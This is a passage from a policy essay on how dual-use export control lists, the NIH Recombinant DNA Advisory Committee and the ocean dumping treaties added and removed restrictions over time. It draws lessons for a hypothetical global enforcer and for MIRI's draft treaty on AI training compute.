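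The missile regime expanded by relaxing its payload threshold. Its strictest category still covers rockets and drones that exceed the original range and payload, but its second category covers those that can fly 300 km with any payload, as well as dual-use parts and materials. In 2009 the United States asked members to consider emerging technologies, including satellite navigation receivers, laser welding and ball bearings. Raising a technology for discussion does not add it to the list, but ball bearings are probably used in nearly every branch of engineering.

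Between 2010 and 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group systematically reviewed its lists for the first time in decades. Governments submitted about 120 proposals, only a few of them for deletions, and the group adopted 54, removing very little. Members reasoned that the lists should stay "non-proliferation proof", and that licensing officers could take account of economic harm later. The people writing the lists could therefore err towards including too much. If a listing meant a ban, no official could later let harmless cases through.

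### How a laser gets onto the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and handles far more changes than the other regimes, perhaps 60 proposals in an ordinary year. One proposal in 2007 concerned fibre lasers. According to the justification Evans quotes, these lasers are small, light and efficient enough to run on batteries, so soldiers could carry weapons that dazzle people hundreds of metres or even kilometres away.

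The standard form for such a proposal has thirteen parts, including the current wording, the proposed wording and the technical case. The government that submits it has to address several criteria. The item should matter to military capability, and suppliers outside the Arrangement should not be selling it freely. Governments should be able to control it and describe it objectively, and no other regime should already cover it.

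Governments upload their proposals in early March. An Expert Group of officials reviews them, sometimes joined by a company's engineers as members of a national delegation. The group polls the members on each proposal, sends difficult ones to technical working groups, and negotiates the figures during the summer. If nobody objects in the autumn, the text goes to the annual Plenary in December. By an unwritten rule, a proposal that still hasn't been agreed after three years is dropped.

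The Plenary of 3–4 December 2025 revised the laser entries again, including those for lasers common in car-making, shipbuilding and aerospace, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Nobody's legal duties changed until governments acted. In September, the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the European Commission had incorporated the 2025 decisions into the EU list. The European Parliament and national governments then had two months to examine the new list, which took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* by the software firm AEB. Britain planned to follow in early December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). A proposal a government filed in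 March 2025 would therefore have taken about twenty months to become European law.

A company or university that wants an entry removed must likewise persuade its own government to propose the change, and that government must get 41 others to agree. Some governments make this easier than others. The US Department of Commerce, for example, holds regular meetings where companies, academics and campaigners can suggest changes.

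### Parameters and exemptions

Dual-use entries describe goods by their measurable properties. The EU list, for example, controls cameras whose sensors use a particular heat-sensitive material and respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, rather than all infrared cameras. Under Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, members should avoid controls that depend on what the buyer will do with the item. Exporters then do not have to guess at buyers' motives, and officials have less discretion in applying the list.

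Numerical thresholds go out of date. CoCom had great difficulty defining a powerful computer and eventually invented a measure, "composite theoretical performance", that no manufacturer used, so companies had to make special measurements to find out whether their products were on the list. Wassenaar inherited this threshold in the 1990s. A change then took about two years to go from proposal to national law, and computers could double in performance in that time, so members had to guess where the market would be. Once people could link ordinary machines into a supercomputer, a limit on single machines became mostly meaningless. MIRI's limits on training computation would presumably go out of date too, but they would become too loose rather than too strict as algorithms improved.

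Members can also narrow an entry with a decontrol note, which exempts items its wording would otherwise cover. When translators put the entry on unmanned aerial vehicles into Russian, it turned out to cover model aircraft too, so Wassenaar added a note to exclude them. The EU left this note out of its own list.

The general exemptions matter more to scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) exempts transfers of technology that is "in the public domain", is "basic scientific research", or is the minimum information needed for a patent application. Basic research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A physicist who studies how a new material conducts heat can send her data to a colleague abroad, but an engineer who uses the same material to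 build a better infrared sensor may need a licence to email his results.

The exemption for basic research is the closest the export control system comes to a general rule keeping officials out of science, and it has held up fairly well. But governments can accept it because they mainly fear that hostile states will acquire equipment and know-how. If they feared a discovery itself, as Bostrom sometimes does, the exemption would leave that discovery uncontrolled.

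### Why it is easier to add than to remove

Evans reports a generally accepted rule that states may add items to the common lists when writing their national lists, but may not leave any out. Lists therefore lengthen more easily than they shorten. One government can add an item to its national list within days, but removing one from a common list takes at least a year and the consent of every member. The regimes have no general sunset clause that would force members to justify old entries again. Wassenaar occasionally attaches an expiry date to an individual entry, and in 2012 three entries had one.

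The EU has made it easier for one member state's additions to its control list to spread to others. In July 2026 it published a compilation of its members' national lists, and any member state may now require licences for goods on another's list (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

The rule against subtraction is sensible because if each member could drop whatever it liked, buyers would go to whichever country had dropped the item they wanted, and the common list would have little effect. But the Declaration of London had a similar asymmetry, and its lists grew to cover nearly all trade within a few years. The modern lists have not grown that far.

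The difference probably comes from whose sales a list restricts. In 1915 a belligerent listed goods that other people wanted to sell, whereas a government that lists a machine tool today mostly hurts its own manufacturers, who complain. Wassenaar's list covers a good deal of ordinary commerce, and its members do remove items. In December 2025 they deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they now consider to have no military significance. Nuclear and chemical weapons technology makes up a much smaller part of trade, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group removed hardly anything in its three-year review.

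If this is right, a list of forbidden research would be harder to shorten than a list of forbidden exports. Scientists whose work is still years from a product have no sales to lose and no industry association to lobby for them, and their government may not notice that it has given something up.

### Catch-all clauses

A catch-all clause extends controls to unlisted items when someone suspects a dangerous use. The Australia Group adopted one in 2002, the first that any of these regimes made public, and the missile and nuclear regimes did the same within two years. Under the EU's version, a company that wants to export an ordinary pump needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the buyer may be working on chemical weapons. If the company already knows this, it has to notify the authorities. Member states can go further and require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion,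 and the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) lists the measures they have taken.

These clauses bring back the question of motive, which the 1946 atomic plan had deliberately avoided. Exports are still permitted by default, but an exporter can no longer be sure that a sale is legal just because the item is unlisted.

The Australia Group has changed its control lists almost every year since it adopted a catch-all clause, so the clause has added to the lists instead of replacing them. In principle, such a clause should let a list stay short, because officials need not control every ball bearing if they can stop the one shipment that is going to a missile factory. One possible reason it hasn't is that the clause relies on knowing the customer. Companies and intelligence agencies can investigate a buyer, but nobody can investigate all the future readers of a scientific paper. An enforcer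 with a catch-all power over research would have to act on suspicions about the research itself, and these would be much harder to test.

### The "intrusion software" entry

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added controls on surveillance technology, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. One new term, "intrusion software", meant software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then either to extract or alter data or to make a program run instructions from outside. Members listed the systems for creating, delivering and controlling such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

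The definition also covered much of defensive security research. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually proves it by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. An exploit often gets past a protection and makes the program run instructions supplied from outside, whether its author wants to spy on a journalist or warn the manufacturer. Oddly, the general exemptions let a researcher publish the details of an exploit without a licence, because they would then be in the public domain, but the researcher might need a licence to send them privately to a foreign company so that it could fix the flaw first.

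EU countries began applying the entry at the end of 2014. When the US Department of Commerce proposed its own version in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, many of them from security companies and researchers who strongly objected. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department shelved its rule, and in 2016 the American government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry. Members adjusted the wording that December. A year later they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The United States did not put the amended controls into effect until 2022.

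The members made this mistake despite taking care. They wanted to stop a real abuse, and their definition was technical and fairly precise, as the guidelines ask. But attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so no description of the technique could distinguish them, and the members eventually had to add exemptions based on purpose.

Correcting the text took four years, which is quick for these regimes. The critics had unusual advantages, because they included some of the richest companies in the world, and one of the most powerful members had not yet implemented the entry and could refuse to while it negotiated. Under a single global enforcer, researchers would have had to stop sharing exploits first and argue afterwards that the ban was doing harm.

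### Russia's veto and the move to national lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, has a veto. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reports that Russia has blocked new dual-use listings since 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. Evans had already noted that several states sometimes rejected every change in a given year to make a wider political point. Such vetoes slow the growth of a list for reasons unrelated to whether the items are dangerous.

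Other governments acted without Russia. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden all introduced national controls on emerging technologies that differed in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission worried about an "incoherent patchwork", in which a buyer could move goods through whichever EU country had not listed them. But it could not write a common list on its own authority because, except for surveillance technology, the EU may only list what its members have agreed to in the international regimes (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025).

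The Commission had suggested a way round this in a White Paper of January 2024, described in Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. EU law lets the Commission update the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". According to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission's power extends to such commitments even when Wassenaar has not yet added the items to its own list. This ingenious reading lets the Commission use the language of international agreement even though one country did not agree.

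The resulting list, adopted in September 2025, added quantum computers and their cooling systems, equipment for making advanced chips, metal 3D printers, and machines that synthesize peptides. It took effect on 15 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, and contains more than 1,800 items. Britain adopted similar entries in December. The EU's 2026 update added more chip-making equipment and advanced processors, again based partly on commitments among EU governments.

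The United States has gone further on its own. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies from certain countries. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The concern is more with how people in third countries use the chips over the internet than with the shipments themselves. National lists can also shrink, as when the same rule formally repealed an earlier set of AI chip controls that had never been enforced.

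Wassenaar still functions despite Russia's veto. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, finds that the regimes were still making small updates and that nobody was seriously trying to dismantle them. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that some officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. For now, members can agree on clarifications and deletions to the shared list, while many of them add the contested items to their national lists.

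National additions mostly escape scrutiny by governments that disagree. Legal experts cited by WorldECR see the 2025 EU list as part of a broader "economic security toolkit". Economic security is a wider aim than Wassenaar's stated one of preventing destabilizing build-ups of arms. Oversight of the European Commission's power to amend the list has also been light. That power ran for five years from September 2021, and the Commission had to report on its use at least nine months before it expired. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months after that deadline. In about two pages, the Commission counts six updates to the list and requests a tacit extension of its power for another five years.

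The need for consensus has therefore slowed the common list's growth and shifted much of it elsewhere. Whether that is a failure depends on how dangerous the items are. If quantum computers and chip-making machines are as dangerous as most Wassenaar members seem to believe, a single hostile government was blocking a reasonable precaution, and the others were right to act without it. MIRI's draft would still let a government ban at home something it had failed to get banned worldwide, but not permit anything the United States and China had agreed to forbid.

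## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and how its reviews shrank

Export control lists have mostly grown, but the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee gave up nearly all of its power. It advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, on experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing DNA from different organisms. In the late 1970s, federally funded laboratories had to follow the committee's rules for this work. By about 1982 little of this oversight remained, and local committees did most of it. In 2019 the national committee stopped reviewing individual experiments.

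The committee was much weaker than a global enforcer would be, since it could not fine or imprison anyone. But it too had to judge a new technology before anybody knew how dangerous it was, and later decide when precautions were no longer needed.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Donald Fredrickson (1991), who became director of NIH in 1975, describes how the controversy began. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Some batches of polio vaccine had already exposed people to the virus. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Biologists did this sort of work in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a virus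 they were handling might cause cancer in humans.

In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first was giving bacteria a resistance gene of a kind their species did not already have. The second was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They also wrote that joining other animal DNA to plasmids should "not be undertaken lightly". The list was short and specific, and scientists complied voluntarily. The signatories also wanted NIH to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October.

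About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should continue. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about negligence suits, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Berg and his fellow organizers spent the night drafting a statement that allowed work to resume with safeguards but kept some experiments off limits.

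Berg called the final vote on the statement the next day. The biologist Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, and four or five people, including James Watson, voted against it. A day later the new NIH committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The first official list of dangerous experiments was therefore mostly the work of people who wanted to do such experiments and to stop the government from writing the list.

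### The 1976 guidelines

The committee spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes its members as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure", meaning that they voted on how serious each unproven hazard was. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, to the committee's dismay, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

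The guidelines assigned permitted experiments to four levels of containment. The lowest was for organisms that scientists considered harmless, while the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and elaborate ventilation. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments. Researchers could not deliberately release recombinant organisms into the environment, clone the genes for potent toxins, or give microbes drug resistance that they would not acquire naturally if it might make a disease harder to treat. Scientists even needed NIH's approval to change a project that was already under way. Laboratories with federal funding could do recombinant DNA work only if it was expressly permitted.

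American scientists had wanted NIH to make these decisions centrally so that committees at their own universities would not second-guess their experiments. They soon found that central approval was slow.

Fredrickson also insisted on issuing guidelines rather than regulations, which bind by law and carry formal penalties. Scientists followed the guidelines out of professional obligation and fear of losing their grants. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives ease of revision as one of his main reasons, since the science was moving quickly. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, but none passed. If one had, any later relaxation that went beyond its terms would have needed another act of Congress.

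The guidelines were still hard to revise. Within six months they clearly needed changes, but NIH had not included a procedure for making any. In January 1977 the committee began work on a new version, which took effect on 2 January 1979. Before then, NIH held expert meetings and a two-day hearing, the health department's chief lawyer chaired another hearing, and officials worked through 170 letters. NIH also had to assess the environmental impact of entirely hypothetical hazards, under a law that Congress had written with projects such as dams in mind. The revision took about as long as a change to the Wassenaar export list takes to reach national law.

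Opponents also went to court, and one lawsuit sought to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another sought to block an experiment that NIH had planned to measure the risk, but in March 1978 a judge refused to stop it. If the judge had blocked the experiment, NIH could not have gathered some of the evidence that could have shown the rules were too strict.

### Exemptions and local review

The 1979 version of the guidelines exempted many experiments that the committee now judged harmless, and lowered the containment level for others. These changes mainly eased work with *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had used for decades. Responsibility for interpreting the rules also began to move from the national office to Institutional Biosafety Committees at universities and other research centres. The new version included a procedure for continuous revision, which allowed for the guidelines'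 "eventual elimination when the need passes".

Two kinds of evidence supported these changes. Experiments with *E. coli* had gone on under containment for several years without harming anyone. Specialists had also met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to gather old and new information about the bacteria, and experts on infection thought it unlikely that anyone could turn the K-12 strain into an epidemic germ.

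Some of this knowledge had been available from the start. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 rules had not consulted more people who understood infections. Part of the overclassification came from asking the wrong specialists. A global enforcer could make the same mistake, because it would be likely to consult the people who invented a technique, and they may know little about how it would cause harm.

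Further amendments in the early 1980s exempted more experiments and left more decisions to the local committees. Most recombinant DNA research was now permitted by default, but the experts kept a few experiments under national control. Edward Hammond, a critic of the system, noted in 2020 that federally funded researchers still needed the NIH director's approval to give a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. Such work closely resembles one of the two experiments in the 1974 letter.

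### Gene therapy

The national committee could have closed in 1982, when its work was "winding down", according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. That year a presidential commission's report on genetic engineering in humans, *Splicing Life*, suggested that the committee might review attempts to put new genes into patients, and the committee took on this role over the next two years. There was some need for these reviews, since an American researcher had carried out the first such experiments in Italy and Israel in 1980, and NIH later barred him from funding for misleading regulators.

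The committee considered its first proposal in 1988. The researchers wanted only to put a marker gene into patients, but the members split, and the NIH director demanded unanimity. One investigator recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that he found this strange because even his own group almost never agreed unanimously on contentious issues. The committee approved the trial that December, 13 to 0 with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued over the review process, and the team did not treat its first patient until May 1989.

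The field had another regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines and had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products. In 1995 the FDA and the NIH agreed that the FDA would take over the review of trials, and the following year the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee. The committee survived, but from 1997 it could only give advice, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

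In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager, died in a gene therapy trial. Investigators found several failures of oversight, and in 2000 NIH arranged for the committee to discuss trials before local boards reviewed them, so that its advice could inform those reviews. The committee did not regain its power to approve or reject trials.

Even then, NIH estimates that the committee publicly reviewed only about 20 per cent of the gene transfer trials submitted to local committees. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that the various bodies' reviews had come to overlap and were arguably redundant. NIH (2014) accepted the institute's advice to limit the committee to trials that other bodies could not adequately review and that involved something new, such as a method of delivering genes that nobody had tried in humans. After these criteria took effect in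 2016, NIH found that only 1 per cent of trials met them.

NIH (2019) then ended the reviews of individual trials. It was "sensitive" to the objections, but held that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of gene therapy. Anyone who wanted special rules now had to produce evidence for them, whereas in 1976 the lack of evidence about recombinant DNA had been the reason for such rules.

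### The successor and the 2026 draft policy

NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC. Its subject widened to all emerging biotechnologies, but it no longer reviewed experiments. Its members wrote reports on health data and on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

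In May 2025 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed the committee's members to say it would close, according to a news story carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. They last met on 29 September. Five days before that meeting, NIH had filed a new two-year charter for the committee, reproduced in its *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*. The charter put the annual cost at about $420,000, including staff. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that officials gave cost-cutting as the reason for the closure, and that the health department closed 75 advisory committees that year. The closure does not seem to have been based on a decision that biotechnology no longer needed oversight.

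The guidelines remained in force after the committee ended, and NIH (2024) expanded them with new requirements for laboratory work on organisms with gene drives. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on "biohazards".

The existing guidelines apply to a technique, so they may cover a scientist who moves a harmless gene between harmless bacteria but not one who grows a dangerous natural germ, unless a local committee has chosen to cover such work. The draft would cover natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), it would drop genetically modified plants. It would also let a single member of a local committee approve many low-risk experiments, but NIH itself would have to set the containment level for any new or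 emerging germ that the standard safety handbook does not cover.

The proposed policy would thus cover more research but review most of it less strictly, and it would prohibit work with unfamiliar organisms by default. The public could comment until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the current guidelines will remain in force until at least April 2027. The US government has also written separate, much stricter rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

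### Why the reviews shrank

Growing evidence of safety best explains why NIH relaxed its rules around 1980. The timing fits, and NIH loosened the rules most for *E. coli* K-12, the strain scientists knew most about. The National Library of Medicine records that three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. This explanation works less well for gene therapy, because the treatments were still highly experimental when NIH gave up its power to approve trials in 1997, two years before Gelsinger's death.

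The FDA's arrival better explains that second retreat. NIH could withdraw because the FDA was already doing much the same job and, unlike NIH, had legal authority over the products. Some of NIH's power therefore moved to other regulators. A gene therapy trial today still needs clearance from the FDA, an ethics board and usually a biosafety committee.

A more cynical explanation is that scientists controlled the committee and relaxed the rules because they found them annoying. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected early on that NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research. The cynical explanation is probably partly true, since the members knew people whose work the rules were delaying and so heard complaints quickly. But scientists had also imposed the rules in the first place, and the committee kept relaxing them even after the health secretary, Joseph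 Califano, added lay members and took over appointments in 1978, and a former congressman became chairman. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not grasp the technical issues, but he came to think that they had calmed the politics, which may have made it easier to relax the rules.

There is less evidence that commercial interests shrank the reviews. Drug companies discussed the 1978 revision with NIH, and they disliked submitting trade secrets to a committee whose proceedings were open. But few private laboratories were using the technique at the time, and the strongest pressure came from academics. Companies had more at stake by the 1990s, when gene therapy was becoming a business, and they would naturally have preferred to deal with one regulator instead of two. It is hard to tell how much this preference mattered, because the two regulators' reviews did overlap, which was itself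 a reason to cut back.

Reviews could also continue long after the evidence had stopped supporting them. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, complained that local committees had carried out more than 100 reviews of one research centre's HIV vaccines in ten years. The committees still had to review vaccines based on canarypox, a bird virus, even though more than twenty years of use in humans had shown no sign of a risk to the public. The following year NIH proposed exempting some later trials of products that a local committee had already approved. The local committees had no counterpart to the FDA ready to take over their work, and each extra review was little burden to them.

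### The critics

In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, Hammond (2020) argues that the retreat left the United States with no national body to review most risky experiments. A local committee that is unsure about a proposal can no longer ask the national one for a public review, and a member who thinks colleagues are being reckless can no longer hope for a second opinion. Local committees consist mostly of professors judging their own institution's work, and Hammond reports that the required "public" members are often retired professors from the same place.

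Hammond also doubts that anyone fears the rules. Some institutions did federally funded recombinant DNA work for years while their biosafety committees never met, but NIH had never used its power to cut off their funding for such research. Privately funded laboratories can escape the rules entirely. He cites a count of 128 containment breaches involving recombinant DNA that laboratories reported to NIH between 2004 and 2017.

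The research ethics organization PRIM&R made a different complaint in 2018. It accepted that NIH should remove duplicate paperwork, but pointed out that the committee had let people debate in public whether some research should start, such as editing genes that patients would pass on to their children. The FDA mostly reviews whether a product is safe and works. Gelsinger's father also asked NIH to keep the committee's reviews.

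The critics seem right that NIH should have kept some route of appeal, since it would have added little work when the committee was hearing only 1 per cent of trials. They are less convincing about the exemptions of 1979 to 1982, which most of them do not really attack. Returning to national review of routine cloning would have swamped the committee with harmless experiments and left it less time for the few that deserved attention.

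### What a global enforcer could copy

A global enforcer could copy the committee's procedures fairly easily. It could publish its deliberations, seat lay members, consult people who study the relevant harm, and leave low-risk cases to local bodies. Its powers could also lapse unless renewed, as NExTRAC's charter did. MIRI's draft treaty has such a rule for emergency bans, but not for ordinary ones.

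Evidence of safety would be much harder to get under an enforcer. Biologists could show that recombinant DNA was safe because the rules let most of them keep working, and an accident would probably have first made a laboratory worker sick. If an enforcer bans a line of research, nobody builds up a safety record. Even a long record would be weak evidence about a technology whose first serious accident could kill a large share of humanity. The enforcer could still learn something from calculations or from experiments on weakened versions. It could remove a technology from its list if the feared accident turned out to be physically impossible, but would struggle to do so if the accident was merely very unlikely.

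A singleton would also have no equivalent of the FDA to take over its reviews. It could set up a second agency and pass some decisions to it, but both agencies would answer to the same authority. After a ban had lasted a few decades, few scientists would still be working in the field to object to the ban or advise on relaxing it.

The committee's mistakes could also be corrected. NIH tightened its procedures within about a year of Gelsinger's death, and a regulator that can restore a rule after one death can reasonably drop it early. An enforcer meant to prevent irreversible catastrophe could not undo the harm by restoring a rule, so it would be sensible to keep a ban long after NIH would have lifted one.

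This reasoning applies only to work that might be catastrophic. Most of what the committee exempted had never been nearly that dangerous, and was on the list because the people who wrote it were unsure where the danger lay. A global enforcer would probably also start by listing some harmless research along with the dangerous work. It could allow the harmless research to continue under containment, as NIH did, and remove it from the list as evidence came in. If it banned that research too, the research would not produce this evidence.

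## Ocean dumping rules that changed from listing what is banned to listing what is allowed

When a regulator has not yet judged a line of research, scientists may go ahead with it under default-permit but must wait for approval under default-deny. It is hard to say which default works better, because the bodies that use them usually regulate quite different things. The treaties on dumping waste at sea allow a fairer comparison. In 1972 their member states listed what nobody may dump, and in 1996 they switched to listing what people may dump. Since 2008 they have also had to deal with marine geoengineering, the deliberate changing of the ocean, usually to counteract climate change, which they did not have in mind when they wrote either list.

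### The blacklist and the reverse list

The London Convention of 1972 sorts waste into three tiers. An encyclopedia entry, *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Waste*, describes a blacklist of materials that nobody may dump, such as mercury, cadmium, oil, high-level radioactive waste and persistent plastics. Less harmful wastes are on a grey list, and dumping them requires a special permit, which a government grants only on a specific application. Everything else needs a general permit, so even unlisted waste was not allowed automatically. But governments could approve unlisted waste fairly easily, and anyone who wanted a worldwide ban on a new pollutant had to persuade the parties to list it.

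Banning a type of waste could take a long time. The parties to the London Convention did not phase out the dumping of industrial waste until the end of 1995, according to *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, from the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties' meetings. In 1996 they adopted the London Protocol, which they intend to eventually replace the Convention. The Protocol came into force in 2006 and prohibits all dumping except of wastes on a "reverse list", which still need a permit. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* gives the list's main original entries: dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste, ships and platforms, inert geological material, and organic material of natural origin.

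The reverse list has stayed short. In thirty years the parties have added carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed and removed sewage sludge. Banning everything unlisted works for waste because new kinds of waste are rare, and a factory that cannot dump something at sea can usually treat it or bury it on land, so nobody loses much if the parties never consider a new kind. The same rule for research could lose more, because some unfamiliar research turns out to be very valuable and there may be no other way of doing it.

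Carbon dioxide shows a weakness of listing only what is allowed. The drafters left it off the 1996 list, so companies that wanted to bury it under the seabed had no clear legal basis until the parties added it in 2006. That change was quick because amendments to the Protocol's annexes take effect 100 days after the parties adopt them, except for states that opt out.

But a separate article of the Protocol forbids exporting waste for dumping at sea, which also stopped countries from shipping carbon dioxide to a neighbour with better storage sites. The parties adopted an amendment to lift this ban in 2009, but because it changes an article and not an annex, two-thirds of them must formally accept it. Tim Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted 15 of the 37 acceptances needed. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996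 Protocol*, a Dutch government record, adds Japan's in December 2025. The ban on carbon dioxide exports therefore lasted until 2019, when the parties agreed that countries could apply the amendment provisionally. Twelve had declared that they would by the time Dixon wrote.

### Whether iron is waste

Parts of the ocean have plenty of nutrients but little plankton, because they lack iron. Adding iron makes the plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon may sink to the deep sea when the plankton die. Companies hoped to sell carbon credits for doing this, and by 2007 the parties to the two treaties had become worried.

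The Protocol's ban on all unlisted dumping did not settle whether people could fertilise the sea with iron. "Dumping" means deliberate disposal, and someone who scatters iron to feed plankton is not trying to get rid of it. Both treaties exclude from dumping the placement of matter in the sea for some other purpose, provided this is not contrary to the treaties' aims. A default-deny rule applies only to the kind of activity it names, so the parties had to decide whether fertilisation counted as dumping.

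In 2008 the treaty parties adopted a non-binding resolution that distinguished research on ocean fertilisation from deployment. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that research may fall outside the definition of dumping if it meets certain requirements, but that governments should treat deployment as dumping and not allow it. The resolution did not include a detailed test for "legitimate scientific research".

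The parties adopted an assessment framework in 2010. A government first checks whether a proposal has proper scientific aims and methods, and whether commercial interests have shaped it. It then completes an environmental assessment, including plans for managing risks and monitoring the results. A proposal has to pass both stages before the experiment counts as legitimate research. The framework puts the burden of proof on the scientist but leaves the decision with national governments.

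### The LOHAFEX experiment

A dispute over what counts as legitimate research broke out before the framework was ready. In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* was on an expedition to fertilise a patch of the South Atlantic with iron. The experiment, LOHAFEX, was a joint project of Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography. It would be the sixth of its kind in the Southern Ocean since 1993, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended*. The German broadcaster DW reported six tons of iron, and ETC Group's *LOHAFEX Update* (2009) gave the area as 300 square kilometres.

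The objectors included ETC Group, which campaigns against risky technologies, and the German environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel. They relied mainly on a different treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. In May 2008 its parties had met in Germany and agreed to a moratorium on ocean fertilisation. The moratorium made an exception for small studies in coastal waters, but LOHAFEX was to take place in the open ocean.

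Research minister Annette Schavan suspended the experiment at Gabriel's request when the ship was already at sea, and the two ministries commissioned independent scientific and legal reviews. The institute argued that the iron concentration would be lower than natural levels near coasts. It also pointed out that the chosen offshore waters contained coastal plankton used to plenty of iron, according to *German government halts ocean-seeding experiment* (Waghorn, 2009). Its director, Karin Lochte, complained that the environment ministry had known about the plan since the previous year and had not objected. She said the experiment would produce "exactly the kind of data you need" to judge large-scale fertilisation, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment draws fire*.

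The reviewers found that LOHAFEX broke neither environmental standards nor international law, and on 26 January Schavan let it go ahead. The Alfred Wegener Institute's *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted* (2009) announced that there were no ecological or legal reasons to keep it suspended. The Federal Environment Ministry (2009) regretted the decision the same day, objecting that the site was not coastal and that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring. It maintained its reservations pending "conclusive clarification" that the experiment was compatible with the biodiversity decision.

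The two ministries disagreed less about the facts than about whether the experiment should be allowed by default. Schavan wanted to know whether there was a good reason to stop it, and the reviewers had found none. Gabriel's ministry wanted proof that it was allowed and thought nobody had provided any. No international body had the power to settle the question, so the decision fell to the minister whose department funded the institute. A global enforcer would at least avoid this conflict of interest, though it would be the only body that could decide.

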